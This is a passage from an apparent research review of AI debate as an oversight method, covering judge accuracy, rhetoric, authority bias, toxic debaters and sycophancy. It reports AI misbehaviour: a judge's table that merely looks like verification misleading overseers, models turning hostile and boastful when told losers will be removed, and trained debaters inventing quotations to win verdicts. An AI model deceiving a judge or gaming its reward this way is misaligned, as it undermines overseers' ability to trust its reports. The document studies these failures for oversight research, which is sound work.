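| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% | 25% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to verify. It made no measurable difference in the last two, where the judge checked less after the critic spoke and tended to summarise what the two sides said, as if they were witnesses.

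One programming task asked for a tree (a branching diagram) with a given number of nodes and a given total size. Without the critic, the judge tried the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic objected that the program accepted totals no tree could have, the judge worked out a three-node case of its own and correctly rejected the program.

The gpt-oss judge did much worse on another task. The critic correctly pointed out that the program failed when the input was 0, but slightly misstated the program's output. The judge drew up a neat table of test cases, wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for 0, and approved it with 99 per cent confidence. An overseer who only skims the judge's reasoning could easily miss the error because the table looks like verification.

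A judge who summarises seems more exposed to rhetoric than one who verifies, but Elasky and colleagues did not vary the critic's tone, so their results don't show that verifying protects a judge from rhetoric. They also can't say how much the checking mattered by itself. They tested only five pairings, and in the two where debate failed, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so even a diligent judge would have had little to gain.

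The size of the gains also depends on the judge's instructions. In the original prompt, the researchers warned the judge that the proposer's defence might be biased and told it to check independently. When they removed these and two other instructions for Qwen3.5-35B, its score without a critic rose by eight points, and the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 to 7.3. They think the warnings had led the judge to overrule correct answers when it heard only one side. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, perhaps partly because that model then made more formatting errors. Telling a judge to be suspicious is therefore not an obviously safe defence against rhetoric, since it may also make the judge reject correct answers.

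### Debates without rebuttals

Nearly all of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first assessment of the proposed answer. Elasky and colleagues ran a version in which the judge saw only the answer and that assessment. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict as in the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, and the scores did not differ measurably.

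The extra speeches did change 132 of 988 verdicts by Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, and 104 of those changes favoured the proposer. But the judge's error rate only fell from 22.6 to 22.4 per cent, so about half of the changes must have been for the worse. The rebuttals evidently persuaded this judge without making it much more accurate. Rhetoric would have this effect, but honest, confusing technical arguments could too.

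If the benefit of debate comes mostly from the opening, an overseer could drop the later turns, where the debaters can goad each other, and lose little.

There are reasons not to rely on that result yet. A critic can sometimes name, in one sentence, a single input on which a program fails, whereas the long proofs that Irving and colleagues imagined need many turns to reach a step the judge can check. The result also covers only the judge's verdicts on finished debates, so rebuttals might still be useful in training. These debaters also had little reason to fight. One published prompt for the programming tasks described the exchange as a collaborative code review that both participants could win.

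Even so, some critics repeated claims that the proposer had already refuted. One claimed that a cell in the proposer's puzzle solution contained a 7, when it contained a 6. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic repeated the accusation instead of rereading the grid. Another critic made a mistake in tracing a correct program and restated the same faulty trace after the proposer explained the mistake. Neither critic became abusive, but the 2047 debate began to go wrong in the same way. Hostile rebuttals might still do harm even if polite ones add nothing to a verdict.

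### Panels of judges

Adding judges is another possible defence, and Carro and colleagues tried several ways of doing it. For human judges, they put individual answers from people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The groups were right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. The 324 readers were individually right 58.6 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be expected to be right 62.8 per cent of the time, close to the groups' result.

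Giving more weight to confident judges raised the figure to 65.3 per cent, the best result of any panel of people, but the gain was only two groups out of 72. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in these debates, as judges who were at least 85 per cent confident afterwards were right 75 per cent of the time. It would be a worse guide if a debater learned to raise judges' confidence without improving their accuracy, as the lone consultants did.

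Group discussion made judges more confident but no more accurate, much like debaters who escalate. After groups of two to four people discussed the debate for up to ten minutes, accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

The panels of AI judges also provide some evidence about the risk that a speaker with the right answer will abandon it. The researchers instructed each judge to hold either a true or a false general belief about the subject, so that every panel began split into a majority and a minority. The judges read the debate, gave individual verdicts, and then discussed the case. The table shows how often judges whose verdicts were in the minority after the debate changed their answers during the discussion.

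| Panel | Gave up the right answer | Gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

On the uniform panels, judges who were wrong held out more often than judges who were right. In the panels of three, minority judges with the true belief gave in more often than those with the false belief, even though they had reported higher confidence. These results seem to count against the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the difference in the panels of three is not statistically significant, and the researchers suggest that judges may have held the false beliefs more firmly. These judges were also trying to reach a sound verdict, whereas a debater with a reward at stake has a reason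 to hold its ground.

Requiring agreement made the problem worse. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the accuracy of panels in which most judges held the true belief fell from 92.6 per cent before the discussion to 81.9 per cent after it. A single holdout with a false belief could evidently lower a panel's accuracy a lot, though the researchers also counted panels that failed to agree as wrong.

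The pattern reversed on the mixed panels, where discussion raised the accuracy of seven judges from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Those judges differed both in the underlying model and in the personal background that the prompt gave them, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not reliably improve final accuracy under any of the methods the researchers compared.

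## Experiments that give one side a rhetorical advantage

When both debaters use the same rhetorical tricks, the effects can cancel out. To measure how rhetoric affects a judge, an experimenter has to let only one debater use it, and that debater has to be arguing for the correct answer in half of the debates.

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) meets only the first condition. One copy of a language model explained the correct answer to a question in a neutral tone, a second argued for a false answer with confidence and emotion, and a third picked the winner. The judges, built on five small models, sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. But the emotional debater always argued for the false answer, so a wrong verdict could result from the tone or from the judge not knowing the answer. Many of the questions concern popular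 misconceptions, which a small model may well have learned.

### Detective debates with one side altered

Liu and colleagues met both conditions. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom the story's readers had most often blamed. Each side spoke three times, first to set out the facts, then to make its accusation and finally to rebut the other side. Neither side was allowed to invent facts. The human judges saw the debate but not the story.

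For each story the researchers generated one plain debate and 16 altered ones, which makes 68 in all. The altered debates used four techniques:

- Anchoring, in which a speaker keeps measuring everything else against one fact from the opening.
- Fallacies, of seven kinds, such as the false dilemma and the straw man.
- Jargon, which puts ordinary facts into legal or forensic terms.
- Verbosity, which makes the same case at greater length.

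The researchers gave each technique to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the other side in others. They rewrote only the accusation and rebuttal of the side that received it.

Each participant judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit. The researchers excluded 31 people who read implausibly fast or could not say what the story was about, leaving 369 judges, 297 of whom had read an altered debate.

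### How far the verdicts moved

The techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.9 to 14.2. In log-odds the pull is 0.37, close to the invented bonus of 0.35 in the model of escalation. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself:

| Technique | Judges | Shift, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
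| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

With so few judges for each technique, these figures can't show which works best. The evidence is for rhetoric of these kinds taken together.

It is easy to misread the 8.6 points as a gain over plain debate. The figure is half the gap between the last two rows of this table:

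| Who had the technique | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

Compared with the plain debates, using a technique gained the second speaker 21 points but gained the first speaker nothing. Liu and colleagues use a statistical model in which a technique has the same effect for either speaker, so the model can't show this difference. The difference may be partly chance, since there were only four plain debates.

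The published counts imply that overall accuracy barely changed, with judges right 51.4 per cent of the time after plain debates and 51.5 per cent after altered ones. But in the altered debates, they were right about 60 per cent of the time when the culprit's accuser had the technique and about 43 per cent when the other side had it.

An accuracy of 51 per cent is also barely better than guessing, so these debates did little to reveal the culprit even without rhetoric. This is partly because the design gave both sides the same number of prepared reasons and chose the most misleading innocent suspect. The low accuracy also fits a result in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), where language models tried to persuade people one to one. The models were as persuasive for falsehoods as for truths when people had little confidence in their own answer, as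 people do at the start of a detective story. The truth had an advantage only with people who were already confident of it.

Judges had little evidence to weigh against the rhetoric here. Lowering the log-odds of a correct verdict by 0.37 reduces a 50 per cent chance to 41 per cent, but a 95 per cent chance only to 93 per cent.

### Judges who noticed the technique

After the verdict, the researchers asked the judges whether they had noticed biased arguing. About 55 per cent of those who had read an altered debate said yes, compared with 49 per cent of those who had read an unaltered one. Only 30 per cent of the first group could say which side had used the technique.

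Those 88 judges chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the rest. Noticing a trick may have helped them resist it. But the question came after the verdict, so rejecting that side may instead have made judges readier to call it biased.

Noticing the technique did not make judges more accurate. Those who noticed it were right 52 per cent of the time, and those who didn't were right 51 per cent of the time. The side using the technique was right in about half the debates, so a judge who marks that side down loses correct verdicts as well as wrong ones. A judge who spots rhetoric knows to ignore it, but still has to work out which side is right.

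People who said they were familiar with a technique went along with it as often as anyone else, and people with experience judging debates were no more accurate than those without it. Fans of detective stories did worse than people who rarely read them. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, whereas confidence had been a useful guide to accuracy in the scientific debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

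Liu and colleagues analysed written explanations from 242 judges. Of the 56 who relied mainly on physical evidence, 77 per cent were right, compared with 46 per cent of the others. The researchers suggest that directing judges towards such evidence might help.

The gap comes largely from one story. In the necklace case, the marks of a guest's heels in the carpet point to the culprit, while the innocent colonel merely has large pockets. There, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who didn't. In the story of a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest (63 per cent against 76), and in the other two stories only three judges cited any. So the result may show little more than that judges who found the decisive clue in the necklace story got the answer right.

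Relying on physical evidence did not protect judges from the techniques either. Judges who relied on it sided with the altered side 69 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent among all judges who explained a verdict on an altered debate.

### Whether speaking first helps

Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent of the time when that debater spoke second. In the plain debates the gap was wider, at 75 per cent against 32 per cent. If speaking order caused these gaps, it had a larger effect than the rhetoric did.

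Liu and colleagues say they balanced the speaking order, but they balanced it across stories and never reversed it within one. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and always second in the other two. Among the judges who explained themselves, accuracy was 72 and 66 per cent in the first pair and 51 and 29 per cent in the second. With only four stories, there is no way to tell whether the gap comes from speaking order or from a difference in difficulty between the pairs.

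Six AI models also judged the plain debates. They were less accurate on the first pair (5 of 12 verdicts correct) than on the second (8 of 12), and they chose the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts. This is weak evidence that the order effect in people is real, though the stories that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, however, cites earlier work in which taking turns could bias the judge towards the second speaker. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o's verdicts on debates were also sensitive to order. Because an overseer can't assume which speaking position has the advantage, it is sensible to run each debate in both orders.

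### A test of the judge more than of debate

The researchers selected the altered debates for their effect on the six AI models, so the debates are not a fair sample of rhetoric. After all six models had read a debate, the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the technique and none moved away. They regenerated each rejected debate until it passed. A random selection would probably have moved people less.

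However, training also selects for whatever works, over far more attempts. Even a little selection turned up a jargon-heavy version of the fourth story, about a stolen trophy, that left none of the six models picking the culprit. Five had done so in the plain debate. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric and understate what a trained debater could do.

The biggest limitation is that the opponent couldn't respond to the technique. Even in its rebuttals, it answered a fixed plan of the other side's argument instead of the actual words, so it couldn't point out that a forensic term added nothing or that a choice between two options left out a third. The experiment can't show how much of the shift an opponent would undo if it could respond, or whether it would waste its turn complaining about style and lose by more.

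Under the model of escalation, training should lead both debaters to manipulate. No debate gave a technique to both sides, so the experiment can't show how much evidence two manipulative debaters would crowd out.

Some of the techniques are also closer to good advocacy than to trickery. Verbosity, which has the largest estimate of the four, gave one side an additional reason with supporting facts, and a sensible judge should give that some weight. Anchoring requires the speaker to keep answering the opponent while returning to its own strongest point, as a lawyer would. Jargon and fallacies are the clearest cases of rhetoric without substance, and they have the smallest estimates, about 7 points each.

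*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that showy rhetoric adds little to a plausible argument. In the study, 14 models judged proposed answers to questions about images. They rejected 42.4 per cent of wrong answers presented without an explanation, 29.7 per cent of those with an ordinary explanation, and 29.9 per cent of those with arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques. Techniques that other models rated as more rhetorical worked no better than the rest. Explanations also made the judges reject fewer correct answers, so accuracy fell by less than two points, which again hid most of the change.

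These judges saw no opposing argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected slightly more wrong answers when given an explanation, but a calm, coherent falsehood misled the other judges as much as an emphatic one. Removing all the heated language from a debate would therefore not have solved that problem.

### Jargon and named authorities

Jargon makes a debater sound like an expert without naming one. The opponent can counter it by restating the claim in plain words and asking what substance remains. A debater who cites an authority asks the judge to rely on someone else's knowledge. Restating that claim doesn't help, because "a physician says so" is already plain. The opponent has to ask who the physician is and how they know, as in Walton's critical questions. Liu and colleagues tested only jargon, not appeals to authority.

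Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested named ranks on 11 openly available language models. They added one line to exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, stating which answer a certain kind of person favoured and giving no reasons. The kinds of people formed a ladder of four ranks in each field. A version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3 per cent of one set of medical questions correctly without help. These are its losses when the person endorsed a wrong answer:

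| Who endorsed the wrong answer | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | −35.6 |

When the physician endorsed the correct answer, accuracy rose by 38.1 points. A model that gets barely half of the questions right may do well to defer to a physician. But in a debate, one side may invent a physician to support its case.

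The models in this study had at most 32 billion parameters, and some scored close to chance before receiving any advice. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested models, including some larger ones, on trivia questions they had already answered correctly. In seven of the eight models, a note attributing a wrong answer to a verified source overturned 45 to 88 per cent of those correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was again the exception, with no increase in wrong answers.

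Most of the models gave way less often when the same wrong answer came from a user who claimed to be an expert. This is a problem for debate because developers might teach a judge to distrust what debaters say about themselves and still leave it trusting whatever sources they cite. The opponent is at risk too, because a debater who has found 23 × 89 has, like these models, a correct answer and a note that contradicts it.

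Citing a prestigious source doesn't always make a claim more persuasive, though. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, attached real and invented citations to true and false claims and showed them to seven models. The prestige of the journal or other venue made almost no difference. With false claims, an invented citation made three models err less often and three others err more often. Invented citations did the most harm when attached to true claims, where they raised every model's error rate by between 3 and 22 points. An honest debater who supports a correct claim with a bad reference could therefore do worse than one who gives no reference.

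Jargon and named authority seem to draw partly on the same representation of expertise inside a model. Mammen and colleagues took correct answers written in the style of a professor and of a high-school pupil, without saying who had written them, and computed the average difference in a model's internal activity between the two. Subtracting this difference while the model answered exam questions made it less inclined to follow a named expert's wrong advice. Kumar and Chopra used a similar method to reduce deference to sources in four of five models. Such methods can't be used on human judges, and Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the models could still learn from a source that was right.

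### What insults would do

None of this shows how judges react to hostility. The manipulative debaters in Liu and colleagues' study were all polite. An AI model graded both sides of every debate out of 30, with up to five points for respectful and non-abusive conduct. Liu and colleagues required each side to score at least 27, which a side with the lowest mark for conduct could not have done.

Insults could work differently from jargon because they are easy to notice, and judges who dislike them may hold them against the speaker. Goading an opponent with insults would then help a debater only if it hurt the opponent's case more than the debater's own.

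Separating the two effects would take an experiment with four versions of each debate. One side would be either civil or insulting, and its opponent would either keep its original turns or write new ones in response. When the opponent keeps its original turns, only the judge's reaction to the insult could change the verdict. Any further change with the new turns would come from the insult's effect on the opponent. As in the detective debates, each side would have to be the insulting one equally often.

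A comparison by Cai and colleagues hints that hostility neither puts off AI judges nor especially persuades them. Among the 41 techniques they tried, threats received the highest rating for rhetoric and a technique that simply packs in information received the lowest. Threats lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, and dense information lowered it by 14.4.

Telling one language model to manipulate another did not consistently change the other model's opinion in *To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026). The study ran 480 conversations between pairs of models about the causes of climate change, and gave one model the instruction in half of them. However, the other model had no side to defend and no judge to persuade, so it had less reason than a debater to respond to provocation.

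## Simulations in which language models provoke one another

Mangold (2025), in *The High Cost of Incivility*, had a language model argue against a copy of itself and instructed one of the two to be rude. The study aimed to estimate how much of a company's time toxic colleagues waste, so the debates had no judge and continued until one side agreed with the other. They therefore test whether hostility can make a debater give way, as when the opponent who has found the factors 23 × 89 apologises and withdraws them.

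### Debates with one rude agent

Mangold drew each debate's topic from a pool of 64, such as banning beauty contests or expanding NATO. One agent argued for the motion and the other against it. On each turn, an agent could offer a new argument or reply "convinced". A third model, the moderator, checked after each exchange whether the two agreed, because agents sometimes agreed without using that word. In the toxic debates, one agent picked at random was also told to be mildly (sarcastic and smug), moderately (condescending and dismissive) or heavily toxic (insulting and cruel).

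In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) added two more models and ran up to 1,000 debates per condition. The table shows the average number of arguments before the agents agreed.

| Model | No toxicity | Mild | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9.5 | 11.5 | 11.8 | too many refusals |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 7.7 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 13.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 20.1 |

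At each model's highest usable level of toxicity, debates were 25 per cent longer for Llama, 74 per cent longer for GPT-OSS and 143 per cent longer for Mistral. The researchers suggest that larger models cope better with toxicity, but the comparison covers only three models, from three developers, which differ in many ways besides size.

The toxic agent also won more often than its civil opponent. It won about 61 per cent of the debates between Llama agents, 63 per cent with GPT-OSS and 75 per cent with Mistral.

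### Why the rude agents won

Winning here means only that the other agent conceded. The topics have no correct answer, and nobody assessed the arguments. A toxic agent could win by making its opponent concede sooner or by refusing to concede itself. The second is quite likely because, although the prompt gave every agent the same moderate "persuadability" score, an agent playing someone who finds the other side's arguments idiotic would break character by saying they had convinced it.

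A rough check is to calculate concessions per argument from the published figures. A hundred civil debates between Llama agents contain about 945 arguments and end in 100 concessions, an average of 50 for each agent, so each agent concedes 5.3 times per 100 arguments. A hundred toxic debates contain about 1,165 arguments, and the civil agent concedes in 61 of the debates and the toxic agent in 39. The table gives the rates for all three models, with the levels of toxicity combined.

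| Model | Concessions per 100 arguments, both agents civil | Civil agent with a toxic opponent | Toxic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.0 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

Civil agents did not concede any faster when their opponent was toxic, and with two of the models they conceded more slowly. The toxic agents won because they conceded much less often. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold write in their introduction that toxic agents need fewer rounds to convince an opponent, but their debate lengths suggest that toxic agents need more.

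This calculation doesn't account for when the concessions came in a debate. A better test would add an agent that is polite but just as stubborn, which neither study did. If the polite agent won as often as the rude one, rudeness would have contributed nothing to the wins.

With two of the models, speaking first gave a bigger advantage than being toxic did. The agent that spoke first won about 68 per cent of the debates with Llama and 66 per cent with GPT-OSS. With Mistral, it won about 60 per cent.

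### Whether more toxicity backfires

Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold also conclude that severe toxicity may be counterproductive, because GPT-OSS had lower win rates at the moderate and heavy levels. These are the rates they give:

| Toxicity | Won by the side for the motion | Won by the side against |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Mild | 56.9% | 43.1% |
| Moderate | 45.2% | 54.8% |
| Heavy | 43.6% | 56.4% |

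Each row adds up to 100 per cent, including the first, which describes debates with no toxic agent. So the rates must be each side's share of all debates at that level, whichever side was toxic. When the share for the motion falls, the share against it rises by the same amount, and the average is always 50 per cent. The rates therefore don't show whether the toxic agent's own win rate, which was 63 per cent overall, rose, fell or stayed the same as toxicity increased.

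The researchers found no effect of toxicity level for Llama and Mistral. If they used the same kind of rates for those models, that result is equally uninformative.

### Changing the tone turn by turn

Debaters can change their wording without changing their positions, or the reverse, and a debate that ends with the word "convinced" doesn't show which has changed. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) measured both. Groups of two or three newer models discussed 50 survey questions about political and social issues, and before each turn the experimenter told the model to be friendly, neutral or hostile. After every reply, the model recorded how far it agreed with the message it was answering and gave its current answer to the survey question.

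The third instruction, called "hostile", was to stress-test each position and not to agree without a substantive reason. The name is misleading, because a good critic in AI debate would do the same.

The instruction strongly affected wording. Models reported strong agreement with the other's message in 71 to 96 per cent of friendly replies, depending on the group, but in only 10 to 19 per cent of hostile ones. They hardly ever reported strong disagreement, even when hostile (9 of 7,797 replies across all instructions). A separate model that read the replies without seeing these labels mostly agreed with the labels.

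Models in the two-model debates rarely changed their answers. They switched in 4 to 5 per cent of turns, and by the end of a discussion they still held their original answer in 92 to 97 per cent of cases.

Most of that difference in wording comes from models following their own instructions, so it doesn't show how they respond to someone else's hostility. In a follow-up experiment that tests this better, Qian secretly told one model to oppose the main conclusion of the message it was answering, then looked at the other model's next reply.

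| The other model's reply | Ordinary debate | After forced opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agreed | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Leaned towards disagreeing | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Changed its answer to the survey question | 6.4% | 7.7% |

The models therefore responded to opposition with more opposition and hardly ever conceded. Qwen3.8-27B did become less committed to its own earlier statement, rating its agreement at 5.5 out of 7 after the forced argument, compared with 6.8 after neutral filler text. Another model, Inkling, hardly changed its rating.

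When a model did concede, it usually changed its answer too. In debates within one family of models, every model that strongly agreed with a message contradicting it also changed its answer. In the mixed groups, 55 per cent did. These figures come from fewer than 60 turns in total, but they suggest that an overseer should take an explicit concession seriously.

The length of the debates may explain why these models hardly ever changed their minds when Mangold's always did. Mangold's debates continued until one model gave in, whereas Qian's stopped after four or five turns. Few of Mangold's civil debates would have ended that early.

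### Rudeness that nobody asked for

Models can also turn hostile when given only a reason to compete. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, told groups of leading models that only one of them could win and that the loser would "be removed from the platform". The instructions did not mention tone. Another model scored each answer for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims about its own merits and attacks on others.

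In groups of four writing short persuasive essays, the combined score rose from 0.27 without the threat to 1.18 with it. On search questions with a correct answer, it rose only from 0.07 to 0.19. Boasting increased most, followed by inflammatory language and then attacks. The smaller rise on search questions is mildly encouraging for debates about mathematics or code, where there is also a correct answer to find, though the two tasks differed in other ways.

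Accuracy on the search questions also fell, from 24 to 20 per cent, and the average factual rating of claims in the essays fell from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the threat could have caused the hostility and the errors independently. Ma and colleagues then added a fair judge that commented on the answers after each round. On the open-ended tasks, the judge reduced hostility and the answers became more factual. On the search questions, the hostility score dropped from 0.19 to 0.08, close to where it had started, but accuracy fell further, to 10 per cent, so calmer debaters are evidently not always more accurate.

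The researchers also count it as a fault when a discussion drifts from the overall question to narrow points. In AI debate that can be a good sign, because the debaters are supposed to narrow the dispute until the judge can check it.

### Both sides grow more certain

Debaters can escalate without hostility. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) assigned ten models to sides in debates on six policy motions. Each debater gave an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. The prompts asked for evidence and logic, and in the rebuttal each debater had to quote the claim it was answering. After every speech, the debater estimated its chance of winning.

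| Debaters | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies of one model, told that they were equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Copies that could see each other's estimates | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning should add up to about 100 per cent. In 61.7 per cent of the debates between different models, both sides' final estimates were 75 per cent or higher.

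This may be partly because each debater made its estimate after writing its own speech but before seeing its opponent's speech in that round. At the final estimate, it could see three of its own speeches but only two of its opponent's, though a careful debater would allow for the missing speech. When Prasad and Nguyen told debaters to consider why their opponent might win as well as why they might, confidence rose only from 67 to 70 per cent over the debate.

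These estimates were private in all but one of the setups, and the study did not measure whether the speeches became more emphatic. It is therefore evidence of rising certainty, which could lead to rhetorical escalation, but not of escalation itself. The motions had no correct answers, and the AI jurors often disagreed about who had won.

Still, Irving and colleagues wanted losing debaters to resign, and a debater that grows more certain of winning after every speech, whatever the opponent says, is unlikely to do so. The judge also can't treat a debater's confidence as a sign that the debater is right, because the opponent will probably be just as confident.

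### Why a model might drop a correct answer

Models behave quite differently when they have no side to defend. In cooperative multi-agent debate, where several models try to agree on an answer, they often abandon correct answers. Researchers usually attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with others even when this makes them less accurate, which models may learn when developers train them on human approval.

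Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed various groups of three agents from three small models. On common-sense questions, every group was less accurate after two rounds of discussion than a simple vote at the start would have been, though for some groups the drop was within the margin of error. On school mathematics, more than half of the groups improved. Agents changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to drop a correct answer when neither of the other two agents shared it.

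Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not help, and in many cases they dropped correct answers more often. Wynn and colleagues conclude that sycophancy alone can't explain the failures, which varied a lot with the model and the task.

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) examined disagreements in which at least one agent began with the right answer. When two agents debated common-sense questions, 80 to 86 per cent of these disagreements failed to end with both agents giving the right answer. With a judge, the failure rate was 36 to 41 per cent.

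The judge's advantage is smaller than it looks. Without a judge, a debate counts as a failure even if one agent keeps the right answer to the end, whereas a judge always has to pick an answer. Exactly one of the two agents was right at the start, so choosing between their opening answers at random would have failed 50 per cent of the time.

Yao and colleagues found that agents echoed others most in the setups where they most often gave up correct answers (a correlation of 0.90). But the researchers measured echoing by asking another model whether an agent had changed its response to match the others without reasoning independently. This overlaps with giving up a correct answer, so a strong correlation was likely from the start.

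A model may also change its answer for reasons other than social pressure. It may have been unsure and answer differently when asked again, or it may find the other agent's argument convincing. To separate these causes, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compares agents that see only the others' answers with agents that also see their reasoning. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) criticises earlier studies of sycophancy between agents for lacking controls that separate the effect of what other agents say from that of the prompt's structure.

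The closest thing to goading in this research is pushback that contains no argument. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports sycophancy rates under such pushback, on a screened set of exam questions, of 38.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, 10.7 per cent for Mistral 7B and 0.8 per cent for Gemma 2 9B. Models of similar size can therefore differ greatly in how easily they give way.

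None of these studies tested whether a domineering tone makes the problem worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that a domineering tone and appeals to authority help explain why discussion made a panel of AI judges less reliable, but it supports this with only a few examples.

Stronger models are better at resisting a mistaken majority, and discussion can do more good than harm. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave groups of models puzzles in which the solver has to work out who is lying. When most of the group was wrong about a character, Gemini 2.5 Flash still reached the right answer 34 per cent of the time, while the smaller Flash-Lite did so only 4 per cent of the time in one group. Yet individual agents solved 77 per cent of the four-character puzzles after discussion, up from 35 per cent before it. Each false step in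 these puzzles contradicts something in the text, so a correct agent can point to the contradiction, much as a debater can show that 2,047 is not prime by pointing to 23 × 89.

### What carries over to judged debate

The win rates of the toxic agents are weak evidence about AI debate, because those agents won mainly by outlasting opponents that were free to say "convinced". In a judged debate, the exchange ends after a fixed number of turns and a debater that concedes loses, so neither side can win by outlasting the other.

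The cooperative studies probably overstate the risk that debaters will give up their case, for the same reason. The prompts used by Wynn and colleagues and by Yao and colleagues told agents to treat the others' solutions "as additional advice", which is reasonable with a colleague but not with an opponent who benefits from your mistakes. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters had assigned sides, as in many AI debates, and they became more confident under attack. Debaters therefore seem more likely to hold their positions more firmly than to give up the whole case.

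But a debater can still lose by conceding a single point, such as the value of 23 × 89. None of these studies counted concessions like this. The failed payoff prompt suggests that telling a model to care about being right may not prevent them, although training with a real reward could work better than a sentence in a prompt.

Hostility may do more damage by wasting turns. Mangold noticed that civil agents facing a toxic one kept restating their arguments, calming things down and clearing up misunderstandings. Llama's moderately toxic debates were 25 per cent longer than its civil ones, so a debate stopped at the civil length would fit only 80 per cent of the exchange. The missing fifth matches the share of evidence lost in the earlier model of escalation, but that figure was invented and the match doesn't confirm it. Much of the extra length came from toxic agents refusing to concede, and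 nobody measured how much evidence the civil agents left out.

Since models differ so much in how they respond to empty pushback, an overseer could test debaters before using them. The overseer would give a model a correct answer with a short proof, have an opponent taunt it for several turns, and check whether its last speech still includes the proof.

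## What debaters learn to say when they are trained to win

Mangold's rude agents were following instructions. But if heated language wins verdicts, training will make it more common among debaters whose reward depends on a judge, even without instructions. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from the 2026 training runs by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In their standard prompts, they did not ask for insults or emphasis, and they told the judge to ignore persuasive language. Some of the debaters still learned to write in capitals, make accusations and invent quotations. However, the judge stayed reliable for longer with a critic than without one.

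### Two roles and a frozen judge

One model played both debaters. As the proposer, it solved problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. As the critic, it read the solution and wrote a critique. In each role, it could reason privately before writing. The judge, a smaller model, saw the solution and critique but not the private reasoning, and decided whether the final answer was correct.

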